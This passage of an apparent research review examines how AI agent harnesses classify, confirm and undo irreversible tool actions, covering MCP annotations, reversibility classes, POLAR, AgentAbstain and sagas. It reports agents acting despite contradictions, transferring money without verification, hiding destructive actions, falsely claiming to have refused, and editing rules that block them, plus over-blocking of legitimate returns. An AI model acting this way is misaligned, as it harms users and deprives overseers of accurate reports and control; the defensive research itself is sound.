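| reversible | another action undoes it exactly | creating a file, then deleting it | the cost of the undo, usually small |
| compensable | a later action leads to an acceptable state | sending an email, then a correction; booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | always above zero |
| irreversible | no compensation exists, or it costs too much | a settled payment; unique data deleted without a backup | the agent cannot fully meet the new request |

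"Idempotent" is narrower here than usual. Setting Maria's address changes her record, so it would not belong in the first class.

Zhai and colleagues call the last column the irreversibility cost principle. Its proof is short because each cost follows from the definition of the class. They conclude that a better model or planner cannot reduce these costs once the agent has acted, since reasoning cannot unsend an email. Only changes to the tools or the workflow can reduce them, such as adding a way to cancel, making actions reversible by default, or leaving irreversible steps until last.

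The principle is correct, but it applies only after the action. A better model might have prevented the harm by saving a draft or asking the user before sending. A capable agent can also put the irreversible steps last without being told. So the principle is a good reason to build tools with an undo, but not a good reason to expect little from better models.

The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools in the first two classes. If the user can delete drafts and duplicate records, and the old address is known, four of the office agent's five tools qualify and the ratio is 0.8. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least (1 − 0.8) × *n* of a run's *n* actions, or two in ten, should cause an unavoidable loss. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, because the ratio is the same whether the agent sends emails all day or sends none.

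They tested a way to discard less completed work when a user's request changes, using the model DeepSeek-V3 in simulated planning tasks. The agent went back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with the new request, compensated for the actions after that point, and continued from there. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for an agent that started again, and a model judge scored the results about equally (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5). An average below one implies that the conflicting action was usually the last one before the change, and an earlier conflict would have meant discarding more actions.

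### MCP's four annotations

A harness can prepare for these consequences only if it can identify the tools that cause them. MCP lets a server declare four true-or-false properties for each tool. The last two columns of the table give plausible values for the office agent's tools.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | `update_customer` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false | false | false |
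| `destructiveHint` | it may delete or overwrite, not only add | true | true | false |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | true | false |
| `openWorldHint` | it deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | true | false | true |

A harness that follows the defaults treats a tool with no annotations as one that may delete things, may do more damage if repeated, and may reach outsiders.

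None of the four means "irreversible". Overwriting Maria's address is destructive, but it can often be undone. Sending her an email can't be undone, yet it isn't destructive by this definition because it only adds a message. A harness that warned users only about destructive tools would warn them about the address change but not about the email.

The word "hint" in the names reflects a disagreement. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Under the resulting compromise, a client must treat annotations as untrusted unless it trusts the server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*,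 a reference page for developers, is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

A server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files with it, and nothing in the protocol would stop the call. An honest developer can also get the declaration wrong, or forget to update it when the code changes. A company that runs its own servers has better reason to rely on their declarations, for example to decide which calls need a confirmation prompt.

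Even accurate annotations may not help. The sales software company Outreach marks all of its tools open-world because they all reach its backend, as its *Tool Annotations* explains. This is a defensible reading of the definition, but the hint then cannot distinguish one Outreach tool from another.

### A proposed hint for reversible actions

*MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) describes a suggestion from a March 2026 discussion among MCP developers to add a `reversibleHint`. The hint would distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently, since both can count as destructive. A harness could then let Gmail's trash method run, and stop only before the delete method.

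The suggestion has not become part of the standard. The MCP blog listed five formal proposals for annotations that same month, and Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April, lists four drafts. None has reversibility in its title, although one, "Comprehensive Tool Annotations", might be broad enough to cover it. The group can only make recommendations, and its charter still names just the four existing hints.

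A reversible hint would also face the blog's general objection to new annotations. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, it is really a contract, and the code that controls access should enforce it. An agent that wrongly treats a deletion as reversible may be more dangerous than one with no information. Developers can already try the idea by adding a custom field to a tool's `_meta` section, but standard clients will not recognise it.

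### Five classes for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi propose a richer vocabulary outside the protocol, with five classes and a suggested policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing | `find_customer` | act |
| R1, restorable | writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen changed | editing a private file after copying it | act, then tell the user |
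| R2, compensable | a known further action at a limited cost | booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | deleting data that only the hosting company can restore | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | impossible | `send_email` | never act without explicit approval |

A call's class can depend on its arguments, so a tool may be R4 in general but R0 when it only previews a change. A call with several effects takes the class of the worst one. An unknown tool counts as R4.

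The classification is debatable in two cases. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 because the recipient has already read it. Waghmare and Sufi also don't count notices that a system sends incidentally. If changing Maria's address triggers an automatic notice to her, the change can still be R1, even though she is an outsider under the third requirement and now knows about it.

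With the help of AI, they classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of these, 333 are R0, meaning they only read. Of the other 203, more than half (115) are R4. These are draft judgements about a chosen set of servers, so they do not show how common irreversible tools are in practice.

Waghmare and Sufi then worked out which class a harness would infer from MCP annotations alone. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other open-world tool becomes R4. Of the rest, destructive tools become R3 and the others R1. No combination gives R2, because the annotations cannot express compensation. The two methods gave different classes for 118 of the 481 tools for which they could verify comparable annotations.

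| Class in the registry | Tools compared | Same class from annotations | Lower class from annotations | Higher class from annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 303 | 280 | 0 | 23 |
| R1 | 28 | 7 | 2 | 19 |
| R2 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| R3 | 39 | 3 | 4 | 32 |
| R4 | 98 | 73 | 25 | 0 |

The overall disagreement of 24.5% understates the problem, because most of the tools only read data and are easy to classify. Without the R0 row, the methods disagree on 95 of 178 tools, or 53%. Most of the differences err on the side of caution. The more worrying cases are the 20 tools that would run without approval under the annotations but need it under the registry. Fourteen of them are R4 in the registry, and ten of these have a read-only hint.

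### Why 75 of 148 is not an accuracy figure

All of this depends on whether the registry is right. To check it, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

The 51% figure does not measure the registry's accuracy, because the review does not supply correct answers to compare with. Sufi, a co-author, approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Some suggestions were wrong, including one that rated a browser search tool R0 and missed an option that writes the results to a file. Other differences came from how each side read the rules, such as whether to count a possible notification.

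The sample also lowers the match rate because it included every R1 and R2 tool but only 34 of the 333 R0 tools. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the rate to about 74%. The breakdown by class is more useful than either overall rate. The review agreed with the registry on 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools, but on only one of 31 R1 tools, and it rated the other 30 higher. Wrong labels would do the most harm in R1, the class that lets an agent change something without asking.

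### How often the classes would interrupt a user

One hope is that such a scheme would spare users from approving harmless changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two agent benchmarks, counting how often each policy would have asked for approval. Their own policy asks for approval of any call rated R2 or higher. It also has a session guard, which raises a call to R4 if the agent has already read data and the call could send that data to a destination not on an approved list. The table covers the 1,209 runs without an attack, 770 of which had succeeded.

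| Policy | Approval requests | Successful runs with no request |
|---|---|---|
| ask only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 312 |
| ask before every write | 1,895 | 118 |
| reversibility classes with the session guard | 1,904 | 119 |
| the same, with private files copied first | 1,903 | 120 |

Using the classes to decide when to ask the user led to about 1.57 requests per run, as did asking before every write. The two policies gave the same count in 1,196 of the 1,209 runs, evidently because nearly every write in these benchmarks ranked R2 or higher. Copying files first removed only one request, because only one harmless call was a file change that qualified. The guard did better in the runs with planted instructions, where it would have stopped all 29 attack actions that the researchers could trace, compared with 18 for asking before every write.

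A replay cannot show how people would have responded. It keeps counting requests after a point where a user might have refused one and ended the task, and it doesn't measure whether the user would have read the fifth request as carefully as the first.

### When restoring the old state erases later work

A saved copy makes an action reversible only until someone else builds on the result. In a test with text files, Waghmare and Sufi followed an agent's edit with someone else's, then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored the whole saved file. The second restored it only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The third merged the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's change.

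| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | old file restored | old file restored | old file restored |
| in another paragraph | later work lost | left for a person | agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| on the same line | later work lost | left for a person | left for a person |

The results were the same for all four file formats tested. Undoing changes failed differently in Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code. The documented way to undo an agent's commit (a saved set of changes) is to move the project's history back by one commit. If a colleague has committed something in the meantime, this removes the colleague's commit from the history and keeps the agent's. In the tests, the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the error.

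The same undo also failed when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two branches. It restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. Waghmare and Sufi had rated the commit tool R1, but they acknowledge that this label needs a condition.

In one experiment, an agent created a table in SQLite, a small database, and the action was then undone by deleting the table. If someone had added a row in between, that row was lost too. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have shown a perfect recovery.

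Changes to existing rows were safer to reverse if the undo had a condition. The database tool makes each update permanent before it returns, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. But an agent that has saved the old value can write it back on the condition that its own value is still there. If Maria's old address was 5 Station Road, York, the command could be:

```sql
UPDATE customers
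SET address = '5 Station Road, York'
WHERE id = 'C-1187'
  AND address = '12 Mill Lane, Leeds';
```

If a colleague has since corrected the address to 14 Mill Lane, the last line matches no rows and the correction stays in place. In the tests, this kind of update restored the old value when only other rows had changed, and did nothing when the same row had changed.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on the program it runs in. The researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box. The text returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. They automated Safari differently, so the browser itself may not be the cause, but labeling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would still be wrong in some cases.

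All of these tests used a few small, invented examples in which each later edit finished before the undo began. They show that an undo can destroy work, but not how often it would. Even the guarded versions could fail if two people wrote at the same moment.

### POLAR's search for an undo

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to undo the particular calls an agent is about to make, rather than giving each tool a fixed class. An expert first writes down how to reverse the effects of each tool that changes something. Before the calls run, a program goes through them from last to first, finds an undo step for each, and checks any conditions against the current state of the database.

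| How the call can be undone | Score of the undo step |
|---|---|
| another tool reverses it exactly | *w* |
| it is reversible if a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| another tool compensates for it | *w* × (1 − *ℓ*) |
| it uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is the expert's confidence in the entry, up to 1, and *ℓ* is the share lost in compensating, such as a fee. The score of a whole undo sequence π is that of its weakest step:

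φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over every step *u* in π.

POLAR blocks the calls if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the office agent wants to change Maria's address and charge her £80. The address change is reversible if the old address is known, with *w* = 0.99, so it scores 0.99. A refund would compensate for the charge, with *w* = 0.95 and a lost share of *ℓ* = 0.10, so the charge scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The overall score is the lower of the two, 0.855, so POLAR lets both calls run. If the lost share were 0.20, the charge would score 0.76 and POLAR would block both calls. Adding a confirmation email brings the overall score to 0 regardless of the other steps.

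Taking the minimum lets one irreversible step stop the agent, which seems right. But ten charges that each lose 10% score the same 0.855 as one such charge, so small losses can add up unnoticed. The program also never runs the undo sequence, and a mistake in the expert's list could lead it to approve a call that nobody can reverse.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six fairly small models. The table gives the average task reward, from 0 to 1, without POLAR and with it.

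| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

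Rewards rose in eight of the 18 cases. The four weaker models gained in the airline tasks, while the two stronger ones did worse there and lost about half or more of their reward in retail. Current frontier models are stronger than any of these, so they would probably lose more than they gain.

It is also doubtful that the search for an undo produced the airline gains. A separate test with Qwen3-8B let POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version blocked almost every change, yet it raised the reward by 0.087, about as much as the full version (0.080). For a weak agent that often makes wrong changes, refusing nearly everything may work just as well.

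The retail losses are easier to explain. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges there because they have effects outside the shop's system, but a customer who asks to return a delivered item wants that effect. Whether an action can be undone does not show whether the user has authorised it. Kang and colleagues also had no labels showing which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have done harm. POLAR has a setting that asks the user for consent instead of refusing, but they withheld its results because their records of those runs conflicted.

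## Checks before a call and recovery after it

POLAR is an external check that blocks an agent's calls if a program cannot find a way to undo them. Users would need fewer such blocks if agents could recognise for themselves when not to act.

### Whether agents hold back by themselves

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated services. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. In the other, a single change to the request, the data or the tools means the agent should refuse or ask the user. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *a* passes *a*(1 − *a*) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

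About half the tasks ask the agent to change something, and the rest ask for a report. When a task asks for a change, a program checks whether the agent made it, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final answer refuses or asks a question. Both results have to match what the task calls for. For report tasks, GPT-5.4 alone judges the result.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o scored lowest at 33.0%. Scores depended heavily on the reason for not acting.

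| Reason not to act | What it could be for the office agent | Pairs passed, average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| conflicting evidence | two systems give different addresses for Maria | 28% |
| conflicting constraints | "Send it today, but not before Friday's meeting" | 33% |
| high stakes | a request to delete every customer record | 36% |
| ambiguous action | "Write to her", which could mean drafting or sending | 39% |
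| missing parameter | "Update her address", with no address given | 51% |
| risk that emerges during the task | a contact turns out to be a list of all customers | 55% |
| tool failure | the customer search keeps returning errors | 56% |
| insufficient tools | a request to phone Maria, with no tool for calls | 67% |

Agents were better at noticing that they lacked a working tool than at noticing contradictory information. It made no clear difference whether the problem was visible from the start or appeared only in a tool's result. In 74% of the failures on tasks where it appeared later, the agent had already received the result that revealed the problem but continued anyway.

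On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those they should not. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the tasks it should not carry out than on those it should. Models were also no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that called for a report.

Liu and colleagues conclude that making agents better at tasks will not by itself teach them when to stop. Within each model, success on one version of a pair barely predicted success on the other. This is good evidence that acting and holding back are separate skills, but developers can still improve both. Newer Claude and Gemini models gained 13 and 22 points at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. The test ran each task only once per model, and companies have since released stronger models than any of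 the 17 tested.

### Acting first and refusing afterwards

Under this score, an agent fails if it takes no action but also doesn't refuse or ask. The user then gets no explanation, but the agent hasn't changed anything that needs repair.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| held back and said so | 59.9% |
| held back without refusing or asking | 17.8% |
| went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
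| went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The outcome in the last row is the most dangerous, because a user who reads that the agent refused has no reason to look for damage. It occurred in 115 runs, 98 of them on tasks that ask for a change. Those 98 are about 4% of all runs on such tasks. For GPT-5.1, the share was 10.1%.

In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed this out. In another task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a payment was missing and then transferred $500 anyway. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

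Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame such behaviour partly on how developers score agents, and call the result compliance bias. Many benchmarks check only the final state, so an agent that guesses a record's ID correctly gets the same score as one that looks it up. They also cite an observation that web-agent graders give zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks a user's credit card. Such scoring could well teach agents to guess, although a benchmark's scoring rule does not show what a developer rewarded in training.

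One proposed remedy is a checkpoint in the harness that looks for missing inputs, unconfirmed assumptions and missing authorisation before a call runs. If it finds a gap, it blocks the call and reports what is missing, then asks the user, makes one limited check or hands over to a person. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the checkpoint blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability on scenarios where the action was authorised.

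### What the developers measured

AI companies publish the results of their own tests in system cards, which accompany new models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test of destructive actions on production systems, the live ones customers depend on. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 25.0% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 8.2% and Mythos Preview in 0.8%. In a broader audit, Opus 4.6 had several cases of destructive actions that it didn't disclose, while Mythos Preview had none. Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

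This is a large improvement, but at a rate of 0.8%, agents would still fail about eight times in 1,000 situations like those in the test. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and also refused fewer legitimate requests. An agent can easily reduce either error by making more of the other, so a drop in both is better evidence of judgement than a low rate of destructive actions alone. Anthropic also reports that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

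OpenAI's broader category of misaligned and potentially destructive actions includes unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access. In realistic browsing and office environments, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take such actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

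OpenAI and Anthropic count different things, so their results cannot show whose model is safer. Their results also don't measure what AgentAbstain does, since an agent that rarely deletes a database nobody mentioned may still carry out a contradictory request without asking. Both companies have made clear progress on preventing such deletions, but someone would have to run AgentAbstain on their current models to find out how far that progress extends to contradictory requests.

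### When a question is worth asking

An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so it needs a rule for choosing its questions. Kunkel and Doosthosseini (2026), in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future*, point to Eric Horvitz's principles for interfaces in which people and software share the initiative. These include weighing the cost of asking against the cost of acting. In its simplest form, the agent should ask if

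*p* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the planned action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the burden of the question, mainly the user's time and attention. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Changing Maria's address, with the old one saved | Paying £800 to a new supplier |
|---|---|---|
| chance of error, *p* | 5% | 1% |
| loss from an error, *L* | £2, for the time to restore it | £800 |
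| expected loss, *p* × *L* | £0.10 | £8 |
| cost of asking, *c* | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| decision | act, then tell the user | ask first |

Asking is worthwhile once the chance of error reaches *c*/*L*, which is 25% for the address and about 0.06%, or one in 1,600, for the payment. The agent should therefore ask only about the payment, even though it is more certain of the payment than of the address.

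A mistake in a reversible edit is cheap only if somebody notices it. Suppose one wrong address in ten stays in the system until an invoice goes astray, at a cost of £60. The average loss per wrong address is then 0.9 × £2 + 0.1 × £60 = £7.80. The expected loss rises from £0.10 to £0.39, which is still slightly below the cost of asking.

Estimating *p* is the harder problem. If a search returns only the first of Sophia Silva's two reservations, the agent will underestimate the chance of an error. For actions with a very large loss, a developer can require the agent to ask every time, whatever its estimate.

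### Prompts that users approve without reading

The formula applies only if the user will catch the error when the agent asks. If users catch only a share *q* of the errors they could catch, a question is worthwhile only if *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*. If the user catches one error in 20, the value of asking about the £800 payment falls from £8 to £0.40, which is less than the question costs. That would be a reason to improve the question or use another safeguard, rather than to let the agent pay unchecked.

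Many developers worry that *q* falls as the number of prompts grows, because people get used to clicking "approve". In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its permission prompts. This alone doesn't show that they approve without reading, since most of the actions may have been fine. But if nearly every prompt deserves approval, people have little reason to study the next one.

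Web browsers offer more direct evidence of how people respond to warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, but only a third of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked through fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. People evidently heed some warnings, and a warning's design and subject can greatly affect their response. However, none of these warnings came from an agent working on the user's behalf, which users may be more willing to trust.

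Fewer prompts should help, but the classes that Waghmare and Sufi proposed eliminated almost none in their replay. Placing the prompts well probably matters more. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research by Natali and colleagues in which interruptions at moments of real uncertainty kept automated behaviour closer to what people intended than full automation or full manual control did.

They also recommend that a question include the exact detail in doubt. "Allow `create_payment`?" gives the user nothing to check. "Pay £800 to Keller Ltd? You have not paid this account before" shows the amount, the recipient and the reason for asking.

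### What safeguards in the interface catch and miss

A developer can stop an agent from sending an email it should only have drafted by giving it `create_draft` but not `send_email`. An agent that can call both tools could still choose the wrong one. The person who sends the drafts can catch a wrong recipient but may overlook an invented postcode in an otherwise correct confirmation. This safeguard only works for actions that can be prepared and completed separately, such as sending an invoice, publishing a social media post or releasing a payment.

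#### Previews and dry runs

A dry run performs a call's checks and reports what the call would do, but changes nothing. Suppose an agent tries to change Maria's address with an upsert, which updates a matching record or creates one if none exists, but misspells the email address used to find her record. The dry run can report "would create one new customer", which reveals the mistake. Before a bulk deletion, it can show that the filter matches 4,000 messages instead of 40. The agent can read these results too, so a dry run may help even when no person reviews them.

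A dry run misses any effect that its programmer left out, such as an automatic notice to the customer. The data can also change before the real call. Suppose the preview lists 12 invoices from before March and a colleague then enters a thirteenth. If the real call repeats the instruction to delete all invoices from before March, it deletes the new one too. The call should instead specify the 12 invoices that the user approved.

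#### Old and new values, and a guarded undo

If a confirmation shows the old value with the new one, as in "5 Station Road, York → 12 Mill Lane, Leeds", a user who knows where Maria Keller used to live can tell whether the agent has opened the other Maria Keller's record. The user can't tell this from the new address alone. The comparison also shows when a replace operation would blank her telephone number. It helps little when the agent is sending an email or creating a record, because there is no old value to show.

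Kunkel and Doosthosseini built Meta Chat, a prototype that combines this comparison with an undo. It is an assistant inside the chat program Chat AI that proposes changes to the program itself, such as moving a conversation or choosing another model for it, but never makes them directly. The assistant writes each proposal in a fixed format. The program then validates it and displays a card with the target, the old and new values where available, a warning icon and a button to accept. For bulk changes, the card lists every change.

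After the user accepts a change, the program offers to revert it only while the current state still matches the one it applied, much like the conditional database update in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. If the user has since picked another model by hand, the program no longer offers to revert.

The prototype is a useful pattern, but Kunkel and Doosthosseini have not tested whether people notice errors on the cards. It also works under easy conditions, because nearly everything it changes is in the user's own copy of the program, where no outsider has acted on the old setting, and it cannot yet delete conversations. Users could also approve a long card for a bulk change without reading it, which the design is meant to prevent.

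#### Confirming the target

A tool can require the caller to identify the target in two ways, such as by a customer's ID and surname or a storage volume's ID and environment. The server rejects the call if the two do not match. This catches a mistyped ID, and it could have exposed the mistaken guess in the PocketOS case.

Checking a record's ID against a second description works only if the two come from independent sources. An agent that has opened the wrong customer's record can copy both the ID and the surname from it, and they will match. The harness can avoid this by taking the surname from the user's request. Even then, a surname cannot distinguish two customers named Maria Keller, so a street or customer number would be better.

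#### Narrow permissions

Permissions work regardless of what the agent believes or how confident it is. An agent that can read invoices but not delete them cannot delete one, even if a vague tool description, a wrong record or a bad guess leads it to try. Permissions don't prevent mistakes in actions the agent is allowed to take, so an agent with permission to update customer addresses can still change the wrong customer's address.

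Kunkel and Doosthosseini also argue that a harness should never let an agent approve changes to its own authority, and that a person or a separate program should apply such changes after seeing what they would do. This matters for coding agents because they can often edit files, and the harness may keep its permissions in ordinary files. An agent that finds a command blocked could then change the rule that blocks it.

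#### Delayed deletion

A service can hide deleted data immediately but erase it later, as Railway now does for 48 hours with volumes that a program deletes through its API. Any wrong deletion can be undone if someone notices it in that time, including one that the user approved without reading. This has a considerable advantage over relying on the agent to ask first, because the agent doesn't have to recognise its mistake in advance.

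Delaying permanent deletion gives people time to recover data, but they may not notice the loss in time if the data was an archive that the company opens once a year. The delay also offers no protection if the agent has a second tool that empties the trash, or if it overwrites data instead of deleting it. A mail program can delay sending in the same way, by holding each message for a few minutes. The user can stop a message if they see it during that time, but the delay doesn't help after the message leaves the server.

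### A booking that fails at the third step

These safeguards act on single calls, but an agent can also do damage by completing only part of a task. Databases prevent this with transactions, which save a group of changes together or not at all. If the office agent had to change Maria's address in two tables of the same database, a transaction could keep it from changing only one.

A trip is more difficult because an airline, a hotel and a car hire firm each keep their own records, and none of them will leave a booking undecided for long while it waits for the other two. Suppose an agent books a trip to Lisbon, with invented prices.

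| Step | Result | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. book the flight | booked for £180 | cancel it, for a fee of £40 |
| 2. book the hotel | booked for £240 | cancel it free of charge within 24 hours |
| 3. hire a car | refused, no cars left | none needed |

The agent can now cancel the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because a later booking may depend on an earlier one, for example if the hotel gives a discount to the airline's passengers. The user ends up with no trip and has lost £40.

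To undo a series of bookings reliably, the harness has to record each booking's reference and how to cancel it as it makes the booking. Otherwise, a crash after the second step could leave two bookings with no record in the agent's context. Cancellations can fail too, so each one needs an idempotency key for the harness to retry it safely.

Cancelling everything may also be wrong. The user might be happy to take the train from the airport, in which case the automatic cancellation would waste £40. By the asking rule, the agent should probably ask the user before cancelling.

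The agent could have avoided the problem by trying to book the car first, because the request would have been refused before the agent had booked anything else. It therefore makes sense to put the steps most likely to fail first and leave irreversible ones until last.

### From sagas to agent runtimes

Database researchers developed this approach long before agents existed. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and giving each a compensating transaction to run if a later one fails.

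The idea of building agent software around undo goes back to *GoEX* (2024), by Patil, Zhang and colleagues. They observe that people find it hard to judge code or calls before they run, and argue that judging the result is often easier. Their proposed runtime therefore lets an agent act and lets the user undo the action afterwards. For actions that can't be undone, the runtime limits the damage in advance by restricting what the agent can access.

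Letting an agent make a call and reviewing the result afterward would remove many of the prompts that users approve without reading. But someone still has to review the result before other people build on it, and the undo has to work. If the model writes the undo call itself, a misunderstanding that made the original call wrong may make the undo wrong too.

*SagaLLM* (2025), by Chang and Geng, applies sagas to groups of agents that plan together. It keeps a lasting record of the plan and its dependencies, uses separate agents to validate the steps, and runs compensations when a step fails. In tests on several planning problems, models working alone often broke constraints between steps or failed to recover from disruptions, and the full system did better. Those tests are stronger evidence about keeping a plan consistent than about undoing real actions, because a real hotel may refuse a cancellation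 or charge for it even if the simulation allows it.

*Atomix* (2026) describes a runtime of the same name that delays effects, where it can, until they are safe to commit. It tracks the effects it cannot delay and compensates for them if the agent abandons the task. In tests with deliberately introduced faults, retrying work as a transaction raised the task success rate.

Holding effects back is the stronger of these two protections because it leaves nothing to compensate for. In the Lisbon example, the runtime could queue a message to Maria about the travel dates until all three bookings had succeeded. But it cannot queue the flight booking if the agent needs the confirmed arrival time to choose a hotel.

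None of these systems can take back information that has reached someone else. Cancelling the hotel booking removes it from the hotel's records, but the clerk may already have read the guest's passport number and saved a copy. The agent can ask the hotel to delete the number, but it cannot check that every copy is gone.

A runtime can protect private information only before it is sent, by delaying messages until the rest of the task has succeeded and by sending no more than each step needs. A hotel, for example, can hold a room under a name without a passport number. Some disclosures still have to come early. If the agent must ask about step-free access before booking, the hotel learns something about the guest's health even if the trip never takes place.
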